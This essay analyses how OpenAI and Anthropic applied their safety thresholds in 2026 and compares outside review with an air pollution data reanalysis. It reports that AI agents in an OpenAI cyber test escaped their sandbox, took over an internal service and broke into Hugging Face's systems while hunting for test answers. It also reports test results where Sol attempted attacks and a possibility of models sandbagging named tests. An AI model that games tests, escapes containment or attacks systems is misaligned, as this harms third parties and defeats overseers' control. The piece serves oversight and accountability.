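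OpenAI also used different standards of proof for cyber ability and autonomy. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out the cyber ability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had not yet seen evidence of any. If OpenAI had also assumed autonomy until it could rule it out, the safeguards would probably have been necessary on either reading of the table.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, Nolan reported, and no finding, fine or settlement has become public, so the complaint produced no official interpretation that other companies could follow. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Companies can change their own rules, so OpenAI could have published a corrected framework before the release, which would have left much less to argue about.

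### July: below Critical, then a break-in

On July 9 OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats them as High but below Critical. Sol and its smaller sibling Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but in tests they were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

By then, agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cyber test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, so that the results would show the models' full ability.

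OpenAI discovered the connection on July 20, so the system card was not a knowing denial. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that staff had found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. The company restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

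Of the two models involved, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work. Sol had a smaller role, and some of its agents repeated or reused other agents' findings.

### The argument over Critical

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported on July 25 that several experts thought the models had probably reached the Critical threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion, because the agents had worked alone over a weekend, tried different ways in and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network stressed that a model had escaped through an unknown flaw and attacked another company, and said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the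 threshold worked.

Johnston also identified the framework's reference to zero-days "of all severity levels" as the wording that left OpenAI the most room to deny that the threshold had been met. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the July zero-days qualified. Perhaps a model would have to show that it could take control of the core of an operating system to qualify.

That phrase is hard to apply because it could mean either that a model must be able to exploit even the most severe flaws or that it must have demonstrated exploits at every level, including the trivial ones. But the phrase applies only to the zero-day route to Critical. To deny that the prototype was Critical, OpenAI would also have had to deny that the prototype had carried out a novel attack on a hardened target. That became harder in August, when OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully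 attack hardened production environments". The agents had gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines.

OpenAI could still have reasonably argued that its models had not met the Critical standard. The threshold describes what "a model" can do, whereas in July many agents, running on two models, had shared their discoveries. Some of their methods were familiar, so a security expert might question how novel the attack was. OpenAI did not make these arguments to Nolan. When asked whether the models had met the standard, a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

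### Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had already told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought the delay might be the first time a leading company had slowed down because of its own AI's capabilities. Constantin also asked whether the delay had come too late, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

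OpenAI's partial pause does not look like the halt described in the framework, but OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. Under the framework, the halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards in advance, so in August it was writing the rules that its delayed projects had to meet.

On August 18, OpenAI reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. The safeguards it now needed went beyond the existing framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of that document dates from 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework *before* any model reached the Critical threshold.

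OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it rated Astra Critical under the old definitions. OpenAI described expert-led tests in which Astra took over a computer through its web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. During a benchmark on known flaws, Astra also found and exploited two unknown ones.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI accepted that its limits on Astra would also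 block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The evidence on Astra can be compared with what OpenAI published about July.

| Wording of the Critical threshold | July break-in | Astra's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days "of all severity levels" | Full control of at least one production machine; range of severities unclear | Full control of an operating system; range of severities unclear |
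| "Many" hardened systems | Hugging Face's systems and a service inside OpenAI | A browser and an operating system |
| "Without human intervention" | Nobody directed the break-in | Experts led the assessments |
| Novel attack from a general goal | Agents chose the target themselves while trying to pass a test | No example published |

The July evidence looks about as strong as the Astra evidence, and stronger on autonomy. OpenAI may have had more evidence about Astra than it published, and a controlled test makes it easier to tell what a single model can do. But its announcement restated the threshold more loosely. A model now had to work "without a person guiding each step", and the summary left out the severity of the flaws. Under that reading, there is a good case that the July prototype was Critical too.

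A third model makes the threshold harder to locate. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for security researchers. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox, and other serious flaws in a mobile operating system and a database. OpenAI rated this model High. The difference from Astra may be how much of the work people did, but "without human intervention" is a poor guide to that because experts took part in both cases.

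### Did OpenAI rule on the July models?

OpenAI has published a rating for Sol but not for the prototype. On August 7 it repeated its High rating for Sol without explaining how the break-in affected that judgement. OpenAI says it also treated an updated version of Sol as High later that month. Sol's limited part in the break-in could plausibly explain why the rating did not change.

On July 28 OpenAI promised to submit its review to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends ratings, and to a board committee. By then it had shut the prototype down and secured its weights. The August technical report described what the prototype did but gave it no rating. In September OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "designating at this level", which implies it never designated the prototype Critical. The advisory group may have found the prototype to be below the threshold, or it may never have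 decided.

A gap in the framework may be part of the reason. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, but OpenAI promises its standard set of tests only before deployment, and nobody planned to deploy the prototype. OpenAI can choose to assess a model earlier if it forecasts a severe risk, but this works only if the forecast is right. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the prototype because it had underestimated what the model could do.

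The same technical report revealed that a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, had regained control of an OpenAI service on July 19. OpenAI's August 7 statement that Astra "was not involved" in exploiting Hugging Face was true, but a full account would have told readers more about Astra.

### Strategic doubt or honest ambiguity

OpenAI was probably sincere about the ambiguity in February. The phrase about autonomy had been in its framework for ten months, and OpenAI pointed out the problem in its own system card, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide it. It also accepted the High rating when it could have argued against one.

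How OpenAI resolved the ambiguity fits strategic doubt better. On the day it released the model, it chose the reading under which it had no obligations, and it then relied on its lack of evidence about an ability it could not properly test. People can do all this sincerely, but drafts of the framework from early 2025 could show what OpenAI had meant, and an investigation by the attorney general might obtain them.

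OpenAI's silence about the prototype is harder to explain as a disagreement over words. OpenAI never said what more the prototype would have had to do to count as Critical, whereas Johnston readily named a kind of evidence that might be missing. OpenAI also had an interest in not classifying the prototype. If it was Critical, the company had developed it without the safeguards its framework requires, which could have led to another complaint under SB 53. Saying it was not Critical would have been hard to defend in the week after the break-in.

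But OpenAI disclosed the incident, published a long account of its own failures and shut the model down, which is more than the framework required for a High model. A company may also have good reasons not to answer a reporter's question during an investigation, though those reasons became weaker once the investigation ended. OpenAI has promised to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, so if the group considered the prototype, there should be a record.

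Astra is the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply plays danger down. OpenAI reported the possible crossing before it had proof, and accepted delays and heavy costs. But the order of events also suited a company that wanted credit for a very powerful model without a long wait, because OpenAI made the formal finding only when it was ready to announce that the safeguards were sufficient. Caution and the desire for credit would both have led to much the same announcement on September 1. They would be more likely to lead to different decisions when a rating would be costly and embarrassing, so the missing decision on the prototype matters.

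### Wording that would have settled the disputes

Clearer rules could have decided all these cases. The rules below are examples, and security experts should decide where to draw each line.

| Question | Possible rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need misalignment safeguards? | Every High model needs them unless a test named in advance shows that it lacks long-range autonomy | Yes, because OpenAI had no robust test |
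| Was the July prototype Critical? | A model is Critical if its agents, without human direction, use an unknown flaw to take full control of another organisation's live system | Yes |
| Was Astra Critical? | A model is also Critical if it takes full control of two of five named, fully updated systems in tests | Yes, if the browser and operating system were on the list |
| When must OpenAI rule? | Within 30 days of disclosing any break-in, for every model involved, including research models | By August 20 |

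Equally precise rules could have led to the opposite conclusions. If OpenAI had required misalignment safeguards only for models that *passed* an autonomy test, GPT-5.3-Codex would not have needed them. If the Critical threshold had required full control of five different systems, neither the prototype nor Astra would have qualified on the published evidence. Critics could then have argued in 2025 that the threshold was too high, which is more useful than arguing about what "many" means.

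The 30-day rule would have helped most, and it needs no technical definition. If OpenAI had ruled that the prototype was High and given its reasons, Calvin, Johnston and Wildeford would have had something specific to dispute. An outside body could make such rulings, but the rule would make it harder even for a company judging itself to leave the question open.

Companies could apply a principle from contract law to any wording that remains unclear. Courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to follow the stricter reading of its table from February until it published a correction. It would also have had a reason to look for ambiguities before a release.

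Under a precise rule, an attack on a system that is not on the list would not count, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the five that are. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" can help catch dangers that nobody thought to write down. OpenAI could keep the power to use that judgment to raise a rating above what the written rule gives, but not to lower one. A company could still exaggerate a model's danger this way, but it would then have to put the stricter safeguards in place.

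## Anthropic's AI research threshold and evidence outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's critics could cite the July break-in, which was public. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the companies doing the research hold most of it. On November 5, 2026, METR published its study of Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for such acceleration.

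### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's current policy allows two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the normal rate. The normal rate is both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
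- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A doubled rate means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

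Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set a lower bar for replacing staff, which a model met if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In March 2025 Anthropic made this a separate level from dramatic acceleration. The current policy no longer includes it, though Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

The 2025 wording already included expectations, since it counted acceleration that Anthropic had "observed or projected". But it used a fixed baseline that outsiders could at least try to estimate, the average progress of the world's most capable models from early 2018 to early 2024. Outsiders can hardly check the current baseline because it depends partly on how fast Anthropic thinks it would have progressed without AI.

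### Why acceleration is hard to measure

Measures that are easy to count, such as the amount of code shipped, are poor measures of progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If they had previously spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses such bottlenecks. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write more code for each idea they think up or test, so the average line of code is probably worth less.

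Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are inaccurate when asked how much faster they work. The report also depended heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.

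Even an accurate figure for how much faster people work would not be the figure the threshold needs. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Her reasoning can be followed with the numbers in Anthropic's example. If computing power still only triples each year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to make the total 81-fold. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Suppose that this progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and that it grows with the square root of each. Labour alone would then have to increase by 3², or nine times. In general, if AI multiplies researchers' labour by *L*,

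pace of progress = (1 + √*L*) ÷ 2

A company whose researchers worked five times as fast would progress only about 1.6 times as fast, well short of the threshold. Cotra's own range for the labour needed is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This is consistent with her estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the model is rough and the speed-up is self-reported.

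### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, after changing the threshold's wording again. The report covered models up to July 15. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

The dispute was about the other route, acceleration. Anthropic wrote in the public report that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models were a key reason the faster trends continued.

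*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

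At 1.97, Anthropic would have been below the threshold by 0.03 years of normal progress, or about 11 days. No existing method can measure the pace of research that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

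Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible and may well have been true, but it was firmer than the answer the company had given the reviewer. Someone who read "less than a factor of 2" could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might be over the threshold. Protecting trade secrets is a poor explanation for omitting this, because a rival could not have used the admission to build anything. Anthropic may have been summarising its best guess.

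### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its wider study on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

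The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and computing power, results from different stages of training, internal analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since. The answer depends a good deal on the method:

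| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure would understate its progress.

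METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate was for well-specified tasks.

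METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate of 1.9 is treated as a spread of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure meets the threshold of 2. With those odds, Anthropic would fall far short of showing a crossing under a strict rule-in standard or of dismissing one under a rule-out standard. Its policy does not specify how sure the company has to be about the doubling, although it requires only that AI's role in it be "plausible".

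People could also honestly reach different conclusions from the same numbers by choosing different baselines. Cotra compared the new pace with the fastest pace before AI contributed much, and concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the policy also requires a comparison with how fast Anthropic would be going now without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old pace, and doubling that would require nearly 2.4 times the old pace. On this reading, Anthropic had probably not yet observed a doubling in October.

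Outsiders who had seen only the released models had even more reason to disagree. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that those models are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had expected more and was surprised that so many others had not.

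### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the position it stated in its stock market filings changed over about two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had in fact failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
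| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible. In the second amendment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of existing models. The system card was about a single model.

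Another laboratory can in principle check the result of a test of present ability by repeating the test, for example by running Astra against the same browser. It can check a forecast only by examining the reasons for it now or waiting to see whether it comes true.

Still, there is a good reason to count expectations. Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score measures a finished model, but researchers did the work behind it months earlier. If the pace of progress has doubled and a company waits six months to be sure, it will make what used to be a year's progress while it waits. Safeguards that take months to build would then arrive too late.

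But the policy sets no deadline for the doubling and no minimum probability. Someone who thinks AI will double the pace of research by 2035 already expects it, in the ordinary sense of the word, and expecting it is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic said on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold, and eight days later that it had. The company may have been finishing a forecast, or METR's study may have affected its thinking. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders could later have checked a published prediction such as "2.3 times the old pace by June 2027".

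A company could avoid safeguards by declining to form a vague expectation, whatever its private forecasts suggested, or it could announce one early to impress investors. Prospectuses list risks partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, but investors may also like to hear that its research is getting faster.

The determination also had milder consequences for Anthropic than crossing a threshold would have had under its original policy, which promised a pause if protections were not ready. The company now plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and broader tests of its models' alignment. For the whole industry, it recommends much stricter measures, including security that would stop even leading states from making catastrophic use of stolen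 models, but it does not promise to follow them alone. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The report included a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers".

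Anyone who thinks AI-driven acceleration is dangerous should take this reason seriously. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the details would help others do the same, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also lose its lead, so a company that cared only about profit would redact much the same things and could give the same reason.

The reason for withholding evidence justifies withholding some kinds better than others. How Anthropic divides its computing power between types of training could show a rival where to invest. Forecasts of a future model's scores would reveal less about how to build it, although they might push rivals to hurry. METR was not allowed to publish those forecasts, so outsiders lack important evidence about a determination based on expectations.

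Outsiders can check only one of the three conditions for dramatic acceleration, the doubling, and that only partly. Cotra notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz says it also omits METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, although METR did report finding none that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

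Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. This is plausible, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other scientists might have interpreted it differently.

### Cotra's case for transparency

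Six weeks before the study came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where she thought companies' claims were too vague for anyone to verify. She accepted that readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but thought they should not have to trust investigators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

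Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less than employees do from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The best reply is that her first benefit becomes a drawback when the evidence is about acceleration. Everyone is safer if rivals copy a company's published methods for monitoring its models, but rivals could also copy a published account of how AI doubled the company's pace. A second reply is that a company that had to publish everything an evaluator saw would probably show the evaluator much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they are necessary to get such a study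 at all.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, so the remaining disagreement is about how much to redact. The other two benefits she describes apply to acceleration as much as to anything else. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the data again, and without the evidence nobody outside can tell whether this need made METR too gentle. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August wording suggests that it was not, but readers who rely on that are judging METR's character, which Cotra hoped they would not have to do.

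Anthropic's secrecy is much easier to justify for its methods than for the amount of acceleration it expected. It could probably have published that estimate, with a range and a date, without explaining how it would achieve the acceleration. It could also have promised to release the older data after a year or two, when rivals would have less use for them.

### How this differs from the oil case

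Exxon's public statements differed far more from its scientists' forecasts than Anthropic's public estimate of its acceleration did from its private one. Both of Anthropic's estimates were below two, and they differed in how openly the company admitted that the acceleration might be higher.

Outsiders also found out much sooner. Journalists uncovered Exxon's early research decades after the company did it, whereas METR published its objection to Anthropic's wording within three months of the report. Anthropic then declared the threshold met, although it could have argued from METR's published estimate alone that the question was still open. A company trying to prolong doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold would be unlikely to do this. It could still benefit from keeping people unsure about how far past the threshold it is, or how soon the next doubling will come.

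METR saw the data only because Anthropic agreed to share it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the full study without Anthropic's consent. Legislators could read the forecasts in private, so rivals would learn nothing from them unless someone leaked them.

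## Outside judges, from air pollution research to AI

In the 1990s, American regulators also relied on evidence that outsiders could not see, basing a limit on air pollution partly on confidential medical records. An institute funded by government and industry had the records reanalysed, and its report settled much of the dispute.

### The Six Cities study

In *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that people in the most polluted city died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). The link was strongest for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults, found that death rates were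 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted ones. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on both studies when it set new limits for fine particles.

Critics argued that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, and had measured pollution over too few years to know what people had breathed over a lifetime. Dockery and colleagues had themselves written that they could not rule out the effects of risks they had not measured.

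A ratio of 1.26 leaves more room for such doubts than the much higher ratios in the smoking studies. Suppose some unmeasured habit doubles a person's risk of death, and 40% of people in the dirtiest city have it but only 11% in the cleanest. Even if the air did no harm, the habit would produce a ratio of 1.4 ÷ 1.11, or 1.26. But it could not explain why smokers had nine or ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, because a habit that doubles the risk cannot produce a ratio above 2. An honest scientist could therefore doubt the pollution result long after it had become unreasonable to doubt the smoking result.

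Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists pressed for the raw data. Some of them insisted that anything researchers produced with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, and their refusal to publish the records led to the charge of "secret science", as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts.

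### How the Health Effects Institute chose its analysts

In April 1997 a dean at the Harvard School of Public Health asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to reanalyse the Six Cities study and offered it the data. The American Cancer Society later did the same. HEI, founded in 1980, typically received half its money from the EPA and half from makers and sellers of vehicles and engines (28 at the time). HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how it proceeded.

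HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work and ruled out anyone who had been affiliated with either study. People who had spoken publicly about the new limits could still serve, but the board considered what they had said and in what tone. The experts then invited analysts to apply, and 13 teams from the United States, Canada and Europe did. After judging the teams' skill, the experts looked for conflicts of interest, such as doing research meant to advance a position on the limits, collaborating closely with the original authors, or having helped write the EPA's review of the evidence. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Industry and other interested groups advised on which questions to study but did not pick the team.

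Everyone involved signed an agreement on the data in March 1998. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their records. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility, get written consent before showing the records to anyone else, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The team could publish all its methods and results. HEI presented the analysis plan for public comment that April, before the main work began. The original authors answered technical questions and could publish comments with the final report, but took no part in the analysis. A separate panel reviewed the results.

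### What the reanalysis confirmed and what it left open

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. They found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included people, none of which changed the results materially. Their own estimates were very close to the old ones:

| Study | Original ratio | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
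| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

They then tested whether other reasonable methods would change the answer. Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status made no material difference, and neither did adding most facts about the cities, such as incomes or the number of hospital beds.

Some changes to the analysis did matter. Particle levels had fallen during the Six Cities study, and once the team allowed for this, the link with deaths weakened substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, the link also weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. Krewski and colleagues concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible for the deaths. The review panel agreed, and warned that no single study of this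 kind could establish causation.

After this, critics could no longer plausibly blame the findings on bad records or faulty arithmetic. But they could still argue about how much of the harm came from fine particles, and the report gave them better evidence for that argument.

The political dispute continued. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, and that a federal appeals court upheld the new limit in June 2026.

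### The EPA's rule on undisclosed data

In 2018 the EPA proposed that outsiders should be able to check the data from the key studies behind its regulations. The final rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), took effect on January 6, 2021, two weeks before Donald Trump's first term ended. It covered dose-response data, which show how harm changes with exposure. The EPA would give more weight to key studies whose data outsiders could independently check, and its head could exempt individual studies.

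The EPA argued that other experts could then find errors and test different assumptions, as Krewski's team had done. It quoted the statement "transparency is superior to trust" from a 2017 scientific paper and denied any political motive. Some supporters cited regulations that they said had relied on incorrect data. The environmental lawyer Ronald Janke expected the rule to be short-lived but still thought its goals were worth pursuing (Janke 2021, in *Data to the People!*).

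Opponents saw little evidence of a widespread problem and suspected an attempt to suppress research on human health. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* traces the rule to demands from conservatives and industry groups, and notes that it would have been hard on studies that use personal medical information. Although its wording was the same for everyone, the rule would have burdened some researchers more than others. A laboratory can publish its measurements of rats without breaching anyone's confidentiality, but researchers who follow thousands of people for 15 years usually can't publish the participants' medical histories.

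In 2020, the EPA had considered a partial solution, counting confidential data as available if qualified outsiders could access them under restrictions. Krewski's team had that kind of access to the Six Cities data, but it depended on the owners' consent and ended with the project, so officials would still have had to decide whether the data qualified.

Environmental groups sued. The EPA had issued the rule under its power to manage its internal affairs, but on January 27 a federal judge in Montana decided that the rule was substantive and therefore outside that power. The EPA, by then under President Joe Biden, asked the court to strike the rule down, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) did so on February 1. The court ruled on the agency's legal authority and did not decide whether the rule would have improved the science.

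An industry can also request data to delay a rule. *Selected science*, a history of the chromium industry's campaign against a stricter workplace limit, describes a 1996 meeting at which consultants outlined their strategy to industry representatives. They proposed to obtain and analyse the raw data from an unpublished EPA-funded study, in their words, "to forestall" the rule. The industry paid its consultants through lawyers to keep their work confidential.

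### Why the reanalysis was hard to dismiss

Both HEI and the chromium consultants wanted raw data from other people's research. HEI's reanalysis was more credible because of the rules around it.

HEI was funded by a regulator and by companies that the regulator oversaw, so neither side could easily dismiss the institute as biased towards the other. The 28 companies together supplied half the budget, less than 2% each on average, so no single company could do much damage by leaving. The funders also did not choose the analysts, so no company could favour researchers whose methods happened to suit it, as companies do in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection.

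With full access to the data, Krewski's team could check things that readers of the published articles could not, such as the coding errors. The public plan and the promise to report everything limited how the team could use that access. Without these commitments, a critic could have published only the version with sulphur dioxide, or a defender could have published only the many versions that changed nothing.

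This is one case, and the new numbers agreed with the old. If Krewski's team had found a ratio of 1.05, Harvard's researchers might have disputed its methods, and that would have been a harder test of the arrangements.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do not depend on developers for money. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both among the organisations that test models before release. AISI's results on Claude Mythos helped both sides of that dispute, as one would hope from a neutral judge.

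Governments have interests too, including a wish for a strong national AI industry. Official bodies can also reverse their positions quickly. The EPA issued its data rule and, within a month, after a change of president, asked a court to throw it out. HEI had some protection against such reversals because half its money came from elsewhere and its board set its own priorities. Neither AI institute has a comparable second source of support.

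Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. A government institute that sees a finished model for a few days can measure what the model does in the institute's own tests, but it cannot tell whether the developer ran other tests without disclosing them.

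### Testers whom developers invite

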